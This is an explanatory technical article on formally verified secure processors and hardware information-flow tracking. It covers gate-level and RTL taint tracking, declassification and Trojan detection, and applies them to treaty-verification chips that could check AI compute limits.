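# Formally verified secure processors and hardware information-flow tracking

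## What a treaty verification chip must be shown to do

A formally verified secure processor is a chip whose designers have proved mathematically that its circuits keep secret or untrusted data out of places where it does not belong. In hardware information-flow tracking, a closely related technique, engineers label data entering a circuit as, for example, "secret" or "untrusted", then follow the label through every operation to see where it ends up. The underlying model comes from Dorothy Denning's work in the 1970s, which dealt mostly with files, directories and users, according to *Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, 2020). Chip designers had more reason to care about information flow after 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read secrets by measuring how long a processor's operations take. According to *Foundational Verification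 of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026), an MIT doctoral thesis, nearly every high-performance processor shipped since the mid-1990s was vulnerable.

Most of this research is aimed at cloud computing and cryptography, but the same mathematics could also help two states verify a treaty when they do not trust each other. If they agree to limit something, each needs evidence that the other is complying, and that evidence is usually mixed with information the other wants to keep secret. One solution is a small device containing a chip, placed in the facility of the inspected party (the host), that reads the secret data there and reports a single agreed fact to the other party (the inspector).

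Nuclear weapons laboratories have designed such devices. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes a kind in which instruments measure a sealed nuclear item, electronics compare the result with a threshold, and the inspector learns only that the quantity is above the threshold. Writers on artificial intelligence now want comparable equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states accept continuous verification of chip use at declared computing sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "guarantee processor" that authenticates data from an AI chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to do without any processor that both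 sides must trust.

### Certification and authentication

The host and the inspector need different assurances about the same equipment, which arms control specialists call certification and authentication. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines both terms. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will reveal nothing sensitive beyond what the agreement allows. In authentication, the inspector satisfies itself that the equipment reports correctly and that nobody has altered it to give a false picture of compliance. Brotz reduces both to one test, which is that the equipment must have the agreed functionality and no other.

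Showing that the chip has "no additional functionality" is the harder half of the requirement. The host worries about a circuit that encodes secret measurements in the flicker of a status light, and the inspector worries about one that reports compliance whenever the host sends an unobtrusive signal. Either circuit could be tiny, and neither would disturb the chip's normal work.

MacArthur and colleagues point out that the barrier's shielding and electronics, which hide the host's sensitive measurements, equally hide anything that might confirm the host's declaration. Each party also wants to be the last to inspect the device in private, since whoever had it last could have changed it. Buying a commercial product does not remove this difficulty. Brotz counts the product as host-provided if the host bought it and kept it ready before the visit.

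On paper, the host has the stricter requirement, because it must have total confidence while the inspector needs only "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos think this is offset because either party can veto the design, and because a host that exploits its position on one visit will be the inspector on the next. The second reason applies only where inspections are reciprocal, which they may not be in a treaty with many members. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement. They set aside the case where one is not, which is much of the problem between rivals.

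They add a rule that neither side may put a "black box" into the design, meaning any element the other side does not fully understand. Inspectors can enforce this rule for a simple instrument by looking at it or X-raying it. These methods don't work for software and programmable logic, because a malicious function need not have any visible shape. Mathematical proof is one possible basis for trusting those parts instead.

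### From requirements to silicon

A treaty verification chip might add up the computing work done in a data centre and report to an inspector whether the total is below a limit. Such a chip exists in several forms before anyone switches it on.

Both parties first negotiate a requirements document that states what the chip counts, what the limit is and what the inspector sees. Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the registers and logic do in every clock cycle. A register stores a number, and the clock is a regular pulse that keeps the circuit in step. One line of RTL might read, in effect, "if a new measurement has arrived, add it to the total". Design software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. In the netlist, the 40-bit total is 40 one-bit storage cells, and the addition is a few hundred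 gates. Other software turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric pattern of transistors and metal, which a factory then makes in silicon. Finally, the chip goes into operation with software loaded, power connected and seals in place, at a host whose staff can walk up to the machine.

A hidden function can enter at any of these steps. Brotz proposes that the parties start from the agreed requirements, treat anything not in them as forbidden, and check the output of each stage against the trusted output of the stage before it. Most proofs about processors apply to one layer, usually the RTL, and how much there is to reason about depends on the layer. Hu and colleagues note that at the level of machine instructions, the relevant objects are the registers and memory a programmer can see. At the gate level, they include every storage cell on the chip, many of which are invisible to programmers.

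### Testing, proof and what is left to trust

Engineers normally test a design by simulating it on many inputs and comparing the outputs with what they expected. This finds many mistakes but misses many others. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey included 320 people on such projects, and Siemens cautions that no single result identifies a cause. Logic errors remain a major reason for remaking a chip, alongside firmware, power and timing faults.

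Besides accidental flaws like these, a treaty chip may contain a deliberate one. For example, a circuit could misbehave only when a certain 64-bit number appears on its input. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Examining the chip's internal states one at a time does not help much either because, as Lau observes, a design with only 100 one-bit storage cells can have up to 2^100 states.

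A proof covers every input. The designers state a theorem about the RTL, for instance that the output never depends on a particular secret, and derive it from the definition of the circuit. For a real processor the derivation is far too long for people to check reliably, so a program checks it. In a proof assistant such as Rocq, people write the proof, often with automated help, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. A model checker needs less guidance and automatically searches for a violation or a proof that none exists. Lau argues that a sceptical reader of a machine-checked proof must understand the theorem statement but can leave the circuit and the argument to the checker. That would greatly reduce the work for an inspector reviewing a chip that the host's engineers designed.

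Some things still need trust. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold and that the proof itself does not cover. Lau gives the list for a small pipelined processor verified in the thesis. It contains:

- a description, about 700 lines long, of what the instructions do and what they may reveal through timing;
- the definition of what an adversary can observe;
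- models of the memory and of the outside world;
- the Rocq kernel;
- the program that prints the finished circuit in Verilog, a standard language for RTL.

The list of what must be trusted omits the processor's own RTL because the proof covers it. Lau's theorem does not extend below the RTL, so for a treaty the list must also include the tools that produce the netlist and the layout, the factory, and whoever carried the chip to the site.

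The theorem statement is also part of the TCB, and people get statements wrong. While verifying that processor, Lau found that the specification treated certain writes to interrupt registers as secret. They had to be public, because the processor later jumps to the addresses they contain. The attempted proof exposed this error, but it would not expose an error in a statement that was wrong and still provable.

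### Comparing two runs

What should the theorem say about secrets? The classic answer is noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated for computer systems in general and that carries over to hardware. Write *p* for the public inputs, everything the observer already knows or controls, and *s* for the secret. Let *O(p, s)* be the complete record of the chip's visible outputs, with one entry for each clock cycle. Now picture two runs with the same *p*, one with secret *s1* and the other with secret *s2*. The chip satisfies noninterference if, for every *p* and every pair of secrets,

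*O(p, s1) = O(p, s2)* in every cycle.

If an observer sees the same outputs whatever the secret is, they can learn nothing about it. The definition does not rely on a list of bad circuits or known attacks, so it also rules out leaks nobody has thought of yet, provided they appear in *O*.

A single run therefore cannot reveal a violation. If an output wire goes high in cycle 900, whether that is a leak depends on what the wire would have done with a different secret. As a result, a test that checks each run against a list of allowed behaviours can pass a leaking chip.

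Taken literally, noninterference would also make the treaty chip useless, because the inspector's answer has to depend on the secret total and noninterference forbids any such dependence. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) compares noninterference to *E. coli*, as something heavily studied but too simple. Practical systems need declassification, a deliberate and stated exception that releases a particular function of the secret.

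Call the permitted function *d*. For the compute chip with limit *L*, *d(s)* is "below" if *s* is less than *L* and "not below" otherwise. The property becomes: for every *p*, *s1* and *s2*,

if *d(s1) = d(s2)*, then *O(p, s1) = O(p, s2)* in every cycle.

If the limit is 800 billion units, the chip must produce identical outputs for totals of 300 billion and 700 billion, but it may produce different outputs for totals of 300 billion and 900 billion. The observer can learn only whether the total exceeds the limit.

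*A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, works out this idea for programs, and one of its examples shows why the wording needs care. A program is allowed to publish the average of a list of salaries. Someone changes it to copy one employee's salary over all the others first, so the average it publishes is that employee's salary. The paper's definition applies *d* to the salaries as they stood at the beginning, so it rejects the altered program. The same trick could be used on a treaty chip. A hidden circuit could replace the limit with the total plus one bit of some other secret, such as a parameter of a valuable AI model. The comparison then comes out "below" exactly when that bit is 1, so the authorised output leaks the bit. The two-run property catches this as long as *d* refers to the original total and the agreed limit, whatever the registers hold at the moment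 of release.

### Confidentiality, integrity and timing

Everything so far concerns confidentiality, which does little for the inspector. A chip that always gives the wrong answer, "not below" when the total is below the limit and "below" when it is not, still satisfies the confidentiality property. *Declassification*, a survey by Sabelfeld and Sands, explains more generally that permission to release a value is the same policy as permission to release any reversible scrambling of it. A dead chip also satisfies the property. Lau's thesis likewise leaves aside whether the hardware makes progress, remarking that "a brick does not leak secrets". Authentication therefore needs a second theorem, that the answer appears when it should and equals *d(s)*.

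The chip also needs integrity, which limits how untrusted data can influence trusted data. The two-run comparison applies here too. If two runs have the same trusted inputs and differ only in inputs that an adversary controls, such as a debugging port or the software on a neighbouring machine, their trusted outputs must be the same. Strict noninterference is again too strong, because the chip's answer must depend on measurements that pass through the host's building. Researchers call the deliberate acceptance of less trusted data endorsement, and it is the integrity counterpart of declassification. A proof can show that the chip correctly handles the numbers arriving at its pins, but whether those numbers describe all the computing in the building depends on sensors, cables and seals. Brotz similarly distinguishes correctness, which concerns the equipment, from completeness, which concerns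 the whole system.

Timing is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose the chip compares the total with the limit one binary digit at a time, starting from the largest, and stops at the first difference. Two totals may both be below the limit, yet the answer arrives in cycle 3 for one and in cycle 17 for the other. The chip is allowed to reveal that the total is below the limit, but the inspector can also work out roughly how far below from when the answer arrives. Lau uses a multiplier with a similar problem. It finishes in one cycle if either number is zero and takes longer otherwise, which saves time but can leak information when one of the numbers is secret. The definition includes the phrase "in every cycle" to catch such differences.

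A loose timing requirement can still allow leaks. Suppose the parties require only that the answer arrive within 100 cycles. A chip that replies in cycle 40 when a secret bit is 0, and in cycle 41 when it is 1, meets the requirement on every run but reveals the bit. The requirement must therefore state what the timing may depend on. For processors that run many different programs, designers specify this in a leakage contract, which lists the events in a program that may affect observable timing. These definitions cover power consumption and radiation only if *O* includes them, which it generally does not in proofs about RTL.

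### Who chooses the limit

One more gap remains, more in the agreement than in the circuit. Suppose the secret total is a 40-bit number, between 0 and 1,099,511,627,775, and the inspector may choose the limit it is compared with. The chip correctly answers only whether the total is below that limit, and its timing reveals nothing about the total.

The inspector first asks whether the total is below 549,755,813,888, the middle of the range. Either answer rules out half of the possible totals, and each later question halves what remains. With three bits, for example, the total can range from 0 to 7. If it is 5, the inspector asks "below 4?" (no), "below 6?" (yes) and "below 5?" (no), which leaves only 5. With 40 bits, the inspector learns the exact total from 40 answers, all of them permitted.

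Sabelfeld and Myers describe essentially this search as an attack on an electronic wallet. A program that may reveal only whether the balance covers a price tries a series of prices, each half the one before, and reads out the balance bit by bit. Their definition rejects that program because the program itself changes the price and the balance along the way. It would not reject the treaty chip, because the chip's limits are public inputs from outside, and for each limit the chip reveals only what *d* allows. Taken over all possible limits, the property forbids nothing, because two totals that give the same answer for every limit must be equal.

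Sabelfeld and Sands sort policies for releasing information by what gets out, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. The function *d* specifies only what gets out. In their example, a shop may log four digits of a customer's credit card number, and an attacker who can choose which four can learn the whole number from a few purchases. They also note that a permitted equality test can in principle reveal an entire secret, though slowly. Finding a 40-bit total could take about a trillion equality tests, but only 40 threshold tests. Two exceptions that each allow one yes-or-no answer can therefore expose the host's total at very different rates.

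The formal property for the "who" is robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can tamper with inputs learns no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate a violation with one line of code that publishes the product of a secret and a number the attacker controls. The number starts at zero, so a passive observer sees only zero, but an attacker who sets it to 1 reads the secret. The compute chip fails in the same way, because an inspector learns 40 bits about a given total by changing the limit, compared with one bit by watching answers for a fixed limit.

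The usual remedy is to let only trusted data influence what the system releases, but on a treaty chip neither party can be trusted to set the limit. The inspector would vary it to search for the secret value, and the host would set it so high that every answer came out "below". Both parties must therefore authorize the limit. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) uses labels that can express this requirement. Once a value carries the joint integrity of two parties, neither can alter it alone. In hardware, the parties might build the limit into the circuit, or have the chip accept a new limit only if both have signed it.

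Even with a fixed limit, if the chip reports every day on a running total, the inspector learns that total to within one day's computing when the chip first answers "not below". A host that stays under the limit never triggers that answer, so the parties may find this acceptable, but they should decide beforehand. Whatever they decide, *k* yes-or-no answers given at fixed times can distinguish at most 2^*k* possibilities, so they reveal at most *k* bits.

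A usable requirement for the compute chip would then be roughly as follows. Both parties have approved the limit, and neither can change it alone. At the end of each reporting period, in a set clock cycle, the chip gives one answer, which is "below" if and only if that period's total is less than the limit. Apart from that answer, nothing the inspector can observe depends on the host's secrets.

Showing that a real chip meets such a requirement starts with tracking secrets through gates and register-transfer code, followed by proofs about whole processors and the software that keeps programs apart on them. The other party then has to check the proof, match it to the manufactured chip and deal with physical attacks that the proof leaves out. How much confidence rival states would place in the result is a political question, and nuclear arms control offers some relevant experience.

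## Tracking information flow through gates and register-transfer code

The two-run comparison defines a leak exactly, but it requires too many runs to check a chip exhaustively. With a 40-bit secret, there are about 6 × 10^23 pairs of secrets to compare for each setting of the public inputs. Hardware information-flow tracking avoids the second run by giving every wire a companion wire that carries a taint label. The label is 1 if a secret could have affected the value on the original wire and 0 otherwise. Engineers set the labels of the secret inputs to 1 and those of all other inputs to 0, run the design, and read the labels at the outputs. To check integrity, they instead set the labels of the untrusted inputs to 1 and read the labels on the outputs that must stay trustworthy.

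### Labels on gates

Mohit Tiwari and colleagues introduced gate-level information-flow tracking, or GLIFT, in 2009. A GLIFT tool reads a netlist and puts "shadow logic" beside each gate, meaning a few extra gates that compute the label of the output from the values and labels of the inputs. Hu, Oberg and colleagues (2011), in *Theoretical Fundamentals of Gate Level Information Flow Tracking*, derive the rule for each kind of gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs, *a* and *b*, are 1. Its rule is

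*o_t = a_t b_t + a b_t + b a_t*

where *a_t*, *b_t* and *o_t* are the labels of the two inputs and the output, "+" means OR, and two letters side by side mean AND.

Suppose *a* is public and *b* is secret. If *a* is 0, the output is 0 whatever *b* is, so it reveals nothing about *b*. All three terms of the rule are then 0, and so is the output's label. If *a* is 1, the output is a copy of *b*, and the term *a b_t* makes the label 1. When both inputs are secret, the label is always 1, even if both inputs are 0, because changing both to 1 would change the output.

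| Gate | Label of the output | What blocks a secret |
|---|---|---|
| AND | *a_t b_t + a b_t + b a_t* | a public 0 on the other input |
| OR | *a_t b_t* + (not *a*) *b_t* + (not *b*) *a_t* | a public 1 on the other input |
| XOR (1 if the inputs differ) | *a_t + b_t* | nothing |
| NOT | *a_t* | nothing |

A cruder method uses the XOR rule for every gate, so that any tainted input taints the output. If a circuit ANDs a 40-bit secret with a constant whose last bit is 1 and whose other bits are 0, only the last bit of the secret reaches the output. GLIFT marks only that output bit as tainted, while the cruder method marks all 40.

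Registers store the label along with the value and pass both on at the next clock pulse, which lets tracking catch timing leaks. For example, the treaty chip that compares the secret total with the limit bit by bit stops at the first difference. Whether its "done" wire is 1 in cycle 3 therefore depends on the total, so the wire's label is 1 in that cycle, even on a run where the wire itself is still 0.

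Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, state the guarantee that links labels to noninterference. If two runs with the same public inputs differ at some output, then tracking either run alone must taint that output. A single run that leaves an output untainted therefore rules out a leak to that output for every value the secret could have taken, but only for the public inputs used in that run. Any tracked run will reveal a hidden circuit triggered by a particular secret value, but a circuit triggered by a particular value on a public input will show up only if a test uses that value.

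### False alarms

The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, because tracking can taint an output that no secret affects. The standard example is a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of two data inputs depending on a select line. With select line *s* and data inputs *a* and *b*, it computes

*o = s a* + (not *s*) *b*.

Let *s* be secret and currently 1, and let *a* and *b* both be public 1s. The output is 1 whichever input the multiplexer selects, so it reveals nothing about *s*. Gate-by-gate tracking proceeds as follows:

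1. The first AND gate receives *s*, a tainted 1, and *a*, an untainted 1. Its output is a tainted 1.
2. The second AND gate receives (not *s*), a tainted 0, and *b*, an untainted 1. Its output is a tainted 0.
3. The OR gate receives two tainted inputs, so its output is tainted.

Each gate's rule was applied correctly. The mistake arises because the OR gate's rule allows for both inputs being 0, which can't happen here because both come from *s* and are always opposites. The same problem can occur in any circuit where a signal splits and later rejoins.

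Hu, Oberg and colleagues fixed this by adding a redundant term, *a b*, to the multiplexer. The output values stay the same, but the OR gate now also receives an untainted 1, which blocks the taint. They proved that gate-by-gate tracking is exact for any function written with all such terms. But the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is practical only for small circuits.

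Exact tracking is hard in general. If a circuit evaluates a logical formula whose inputs are all secret, and its output is currently 0, the output's exact label is 1 if some other setting of the inputs would make the output 1. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem (SAT), for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The direct method that Hu and colleagues analyse tries every combination of values and labels, so its running time grows as 2^(2*n*) for *n* inputs. The running time of gate-by-gate tracking grows only in proportion to the number of gates.

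The loss of accuracy is modest for small circuits. A 4-bit adder has 262,144 combinations of input values and labels. Its carry output depends on a tainted input in 208,160 of them, and gate-by-gate tracking taints it in 227,864, about 9% more. In a processor, the errors compound, and once the program counter (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) becomes tainted, the taint soon reaches every bit of the machine.

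Large designs also slow the tools that search for violations. *Arbitrary Precision and Complexity Tradeoffs for Gate-Level Information Flow Tracking* (Becker, Hu and colleagues, 2017) reports that solver queries on precise gate-level models can take weeks or longer. Designers typically apply the crude rule everywhere instead, with no control over how many false alarms it adds. The paper offers tools for choosing how much precision to give up.

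They stress that false alarms do not weaken security and only require someone to check whether each reported flow is real. This checking would be more awkward on a treaty chip than in a company, because the host's engineers would have to persuade the inspector's engineers that each alarm is harmless, and might present a real leak as a false alarm.

### Higher-level descriptions

A tool that works on RTL code instead of gates avoids many false alarms. RTL expresses a multiplexer in one line, "if *s* then *a*, else *b*", and a tool can apply one rule to the whole line. Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues built one such tool, RTLIFT, in *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design* (2017). Its multiplexer rule copies the label of the selected input, then adds taint from the select line only if one of the data inputs is tainted or the two have different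 values, so two untainted 1s give an untainted output even when the select line is tainted.

RTLIFT has precise and crude versions of its rules, and users choose between them separately for data and for control decisions. It outputs ordinary Verilog that works with existing commercial tools, so designers do not have to rewrite the chip in a special type-checked language. In one test, a formal tool found that the secret key in an RSA encryption circuit could affect the "ready" signal, which revealed a timing leak. For a 32-bit version of the circuit, the check took about 2 minutes with RTLIFT and 10 with GLIFT. For a 128-bit version, it took under 10 minutes with RTLIFT, while GLIFT reached the one-hour limit.

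RTLIFT's gain in precision over GLIFT was smaller than it appears from the paper's percentages. For a 16-bit multiplier, the paper reports a 36.6% false-positive rate for GLIFT, calculated as extra tainted output bits divided by the number of simulations. Per 100 simulations, RTLIFT tainted about 3,000 bits and GLIFT about 37 more. However, GLIFT's tracking logic for the multiplier was nearly four times as large as RTLIFT's.

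A few false alarms can still make a proof fail, as Ardeshiricham and colleagues found with a shared bus, the set of wires through which several devices communicate. When the bus served requesting devices in turn, one device's requests affected when another got access, which is a real timing flow. With fixed time slots, even the crude rules were enough to prove that there was no flow. A third design gave two groups of devices fixed slots and let the devices within each group take turns. The crude rules reported a flow between the groups, but the precise rules proved that none existed. A treaty chip that shares a bus with the host's own equipment could need the same kind of proof.

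*CellIFT* (Solt, Gras and Razavi, 2022) tracks information flow at a level between gates and full RTL. Design software routinely breaks RTL into "cells" such as adders, multiplexers and comparators, and there are few enough types of cell to write a good tracking rule for each. The researchers tested CellIFT on five designs based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. One was a complete system-on-chip. GLIFT failed on two of the five designs. On the other three, CellIFT simulated 21 to 61 times faster than GLIFT with no loss of precision. CellIFT also detected Meltdown and Spectre-type leaks. Solt and colleagues published everything needed to repeat the experiments, which takes about three days on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. An inspector could rerun a similar analysis on a treaty chip instead of taking the host's word for the result.

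Tracking information flow through large memories still adds a lot of overhead. The *CellIFT* project page recommends shrinking caches or replacing them with simplified models. Both treaty parties would have to accept any such replacement as an assumption. *HybriDIFT*, a later project, attempts to track deep memories with less overhead.

Tracking information flow at the RTL also misses leaks that synthesis software introduces when it produces the netlist. GLIFT can analyze the netlist itself, which is slower but closer to the fabricated hardware.

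### Finding hidden circuits

Information-flow tracking can also find hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a chip) that cause a forbidden flow. Hu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans with Gate-Level Information-Flow Tracking*, tested this on 11 encryption circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with Trojans planted for research. For most of the circuits, they labeled the key as secret and every other input as public, then used a formal tool to check whether any output other than the encrypted message could become tainted.

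In one of the designs, a 128-bit counter counts encryption operations. When the count is complete, the Trojan copies the key into a register and transmits it bit by bit as a radio signal through an output pin. A tester running a billion encryptions per second would wait about 10^22 years to see the leak. The formal analysis took 411 seconds because it looks for any state in which the pin could be tainted, without waiting for the counter. Simulating the labels then showed which changes on the pin carried key bits. Across the 11 designs, the proofs took from 319 to 991 seconds, and Ardeshiricham and colleagues later cut four of them from nearly 7 minutes to about 1.

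Another Trojan replaced the encryption key with the attacker's own. Hu, Mao and colleagues did not know where the key register was in the design, so they could not check that untrusted data never reached it. They instead required that each bit of the proper key always taint the encrypted message. The check failed, which exposed the Trojan, because a missing taint label reliably shows that no information flowed. A pass would have been weaker evidence that the key reached the message, since tracking can taint a wire that no secret affects.

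The method does not cover Trojans that only disable or slow the chip, or leaks through power consumption or radiation. It needs the RTL or the netlist, so it cannot find a change made in the factory. For an inspector, the main worry is a circuit that reports compliance when the host sends it a signal. Labelling a debugging port as untrusted will expose the flow if the signal arrives there, but labels will not help if the signal is a particular pattern in the measurements, because the measurements are supposed to affect the answer.

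### Simulation, live tracking and proof

How much a clean result covers depends on how designers use the shadow logic. In simulation, it covers only the public inputs tested. For live tracking, designers build the shadow logic into the chip, where it checks every run that takes place. A formal tool can cover all possible runs, but only for designs it can handle.

Industry mostly uses simulation for large processors. Ben Gras, an Intel researcher and one of CellIFT's authors, describes a method called X injection that Intel has used "at a wide scale". Hardware simulators have a special value, X, that means "unknown". Engineers put Xs into a place whose contents no program should see, such as a buffer holding a previous program's leftover data, and check whether any X reaches a register that a running program can use. X injection needs no extra logic but gives many false alarms. For example,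 if a simulator adds an X to 0 and then subtracts the same X, the result is still X, even though the correct answer is 0.

Gras's newer tool, IODyne, runs the simulation twice with different data and compares the results, so every difference it reports is real. It can also trace a problem to its origin, and in one case it narrowed 554 injected changes to the one that caused the leak. But IODyne misses flows that appear only with untested data values. Gras considers this acceptable for finding leftover data, which a processor mostly just copies. It would be a poor choice for detecting a Trojan, whose designer would deliberately pick a rare condition.

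Live tracking makes a processor larger and slower. Tiwari, Oberg and colleagues measured this in *Crafting a Usable Microkernel, Processor, and I/O System* (2011), using a small processor they had designed for a programmable chip. Adding live GLIFT raised the logic from 5,756 units to 23,956, doubled the memory and cut the maximum clock speed from 99 to 55 megahertz. On a treaty chip, both parties would also have to trust the added circuitry.

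Tiwari and colleagues therefore analyzed the system before building anything. Their method adds a third value, \*, for anything unknown, such as the programs that users will run or the data arriving from outside. An AND gate outputs 0 when its inputs are 0 and \*, but \* when they are 1 and \*. One simulation with \* in place of all the unknown bits covers every value those bits could take. Each wire also carries a label marking it as trusted or untrusted. They simulated the system until its scheduler had completed a full cycle and returned to its starting state, and checked the labels throughout.

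The analysis covered a processor of roughly 50,000 gates, the small operating-system kernel that divides the processor's time among programs, and the connection to outside devices. The researchers had to specify only 3,264 bits of the 133 kilobytes of memory and other state, mainly the kernel's code and settings. An attacker could control everything else. Preparing the labelled design took 14 hours, compared with 7 minutes for the ordinary one, and the simulation took a few seconds.

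The analysis worked because the system was designed for it. The kernel sets fixed time slots, and when a slot ends, a trusted timer forces the processor back to a known state. At the gate level, when a multiplexer's trusted select line picks a trusted value, the output is trusted no matter what the untrusted program left on the other input. The kernel's scheduling and switching code is only 87 instructions long, and a switch between programs always takes 37 cycles, so its duration reveals nothing. The processor has a cache and a simple pipeline, but no branch prediction or out-of-order execution, two of the features that make modern processors fast. A treaty chip that adds up numbers and compares them with a limit probably needs neither.

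More recent work uses CellIFT's labels in commercial model checkers. In *µCFI*, Ceesay-Seitz, Solt and Razavi (2024) checked four small open-source RISC-V processors to see whether the data each instruction works on can affect the program counter in a way the instruction set does not specify. This covers timing leaks, which delay the program counter, and attacks that redirect it. A proof for one instruction holds in programs of any length, whatever the surrounding instructions. The full proofs took between 16 minutes and 17 hours per processor, and the researchers found five new vulnerabilities.

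Two of the five were in Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan. OpenTitan is an open-source "root of trust", a small chip that other parts of a computer rely on for security. Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues proved 27 Ibex instructions secure and classed 14 as vulnerable. A treaty chip might well use a component of this kind, and formal tracking found flaws in this one even though its design was public and many experts had read it. Meza, Restuccia and colleagues had published a separate security verification of OpenTitan as a whole in 2023. Fan and colleagues cite that work and Radix, a commercial tool from Cycuity, as industrial uses of flow tracking.

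All four processors in the µCFI work were microcontroller-class designs with 2,000 to 3,200 bits of internal state. Larger processors are much harder to analyze with formal tools, whether the tools use labels or compare two copies of the design, so simulation remains the usual method for these processors.

### Cheaper tracking in 2026

Even CellIFT slows simulation badly on a big processor. When Fan and colleagues tried it on the largest version of BOOM, an open-source RISC-V processor that executes instructions out of order, the design grew to 5.81 times its original size and simulation ran about 144 times slower. Their own tool, CEGAR-T, is based on the idea that only some parts of a design need precise tracking rules.

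The tool begins with the crude rule everywhere and runs random test programs. Whenever an output becomes tainted, it repeats the run with precise rules. If the taint remains, a solver looks for a second run with the same public inputs and a different output. If no such run exists, the alarm is false, and the tool finds a small set of cells whose rules must be tightened to remove the alarm. After enough rounds, it freezes the rules and starts a much larger set of tests. On the largest BOOM processor, it tightened 751 cells out of about 136,000. On the smallest one, most of the tightened cells were multiplexers.

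Across six processors, Fan and colleagues reduced the average slowdown from 34.65 times to 1.79 times, and the average size of the labelled design from 5.64 to 1.42 times the original. Much of the gain in speed came from a simpler change: keeping one label per multi-bit number instead of one per bit, which alone reduced the slowdown to 6.16 times. Keeping the crude rules was the slowest option, at 67 times, because checking false alarms took over 70% of the running time. With the tightened rules, at most two false alarms remained in 200,000 tests on any processor.

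The tests checked whether secret data in registers can affect the timing of programs that use only supposedly safe instructions, and they found no real leak. This is good evidence against ordinary design mistakes. But each test was a random program of 50 instructions, so the tests would almost certainly not have triggered a Trojan that activates only on one particular 64-bit public input.

*IFV* (Kibria, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor, 2026) combines formal checking with an analysis of the design's structure to find paths along which secrets can travel, then gives each path a numerical risk score. A company with limited time could use the scores to fix the worst paths first. Treaty parties would find them harder to use, since a path that leaks one bit a day may look minor and still reveal whether a secret total is over the limit.

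### The answer the chip may give

Labels alone cannot express the treaty chip's main requirement. The wire carrying its answer is always tainted, so a tool that forbids tainted outputs will reject every working design. Tiwari and colleagues ran into the same problem with programs that pass only approved kinds of information between security levels, and concluded that checking those programs needs other formal methods.

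In practice, engineers mark a release point, where the tool resets the label to 0. Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues did this where one instruction passes its result to the next, and they added an automatic check that no released signal could reach the program counter by another route. On the treaty chip, the release point would be the output of the comparison. Tracking could then show that the total reaches outputs only through that point.

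However, the tracking does not detect leaks through the release point. The hidden circuit described earlier, which replaces the limit with the total plus one bit of a secret AI model, leaks that bit through this wire. Engineers can catch it by also requiring that the limit be untainted when it enters the comparison. A different circuit might leave the limit unchanged and add a huge number to the total whenever the stolen bit is 1. To catch that one, engineers need a separate label for the model's parameters, and that label must be 0 at both inputs of the comparison. CellIFT allows several independent sets of labels, and each set adds its own tracking logic.

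No set of labels will rule out a circuit that outputs "below" whenever the total is odd, because that output depends only on the total, which the labels permit. Ruling out such a circuit takes the separate proof of correctness that authentication requires.

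## Hardware languages that reject forbidden flows

Engineers can write a chip design in a language with built-in security labels, whose compiler rejects code that could leak information. The compiler checks the source code before anyone simulates or builds the circuit, and the result holds for every input. Tracking tools, by contrast, examine a design after engineers have written it.

### Labels as types

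In ordinary RTL, a signal's type gives its size, such as 1 bit or 40 bits. In a security-typed language, the type also includes a label, such as "40 bits, secret". The label is part of the signal's declaration and limits what the signal may ever hold, whereas taint labels change as data moves through a circuit.

Li, Tiwari and colleagues (2011), in *Caisson*, set out typing rules for a hardware language of this kind. The main ones are:

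- An expression takes the most restrictive label among its parts, so a public number plus a secret number is secret.
- A register may receive a value only if the value's label is no more restrictive than the register's own.
- Inside an "if" with a secret condition, the code may write only to secret registers.

To see the last rule at work, return to the comparison that stops at the first bit where the secret total and the limit differ. A public counter *i* runs from 39 down to 0, and the public register *done* tells the inspector that the answer is ready. An engineer writes:

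```
if (total[i] != limit[i]) then done := 1
```

The line assigns the constant 1, which is not secret, to *done*, which is public. But the condition involves *total*, so the condition is secret, and whether the assignment happens leaks information about it. Researchers call this an implicit flow. The compiler is right to reject the line, because this is the timing leak described earlier.

To repair the code, the engineer adds two secret registers, *decided* and *below*, which both start at 0, and makes *done* depend only on the counter:

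```
if (not decided and total[i] != limit[i]) then
    decided := 1
    below := limit[i]
if (i == 0) then done := 1
```

At the first bit where the total and the limit differ, the total is smaller exactly when the limit has the 1, so *below* holds the right answer. The chip now always goes through all 40 bits, and *done* changes in the same cycle whatever the total is. The compiler accepts this version, but *below* is still secret, so the engineer must explicitly declassify it to send it to the inspector.

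### Caisson, Sapper and SecVerilog

A Caisson program describes a chip as a set of states, and moving from one state to the next takes exactly one clock cycle. Li and colleagues sketch a proof that any design the compiler accepts satisfies noninterference cycle by cycle, so the guarantee includes timing.

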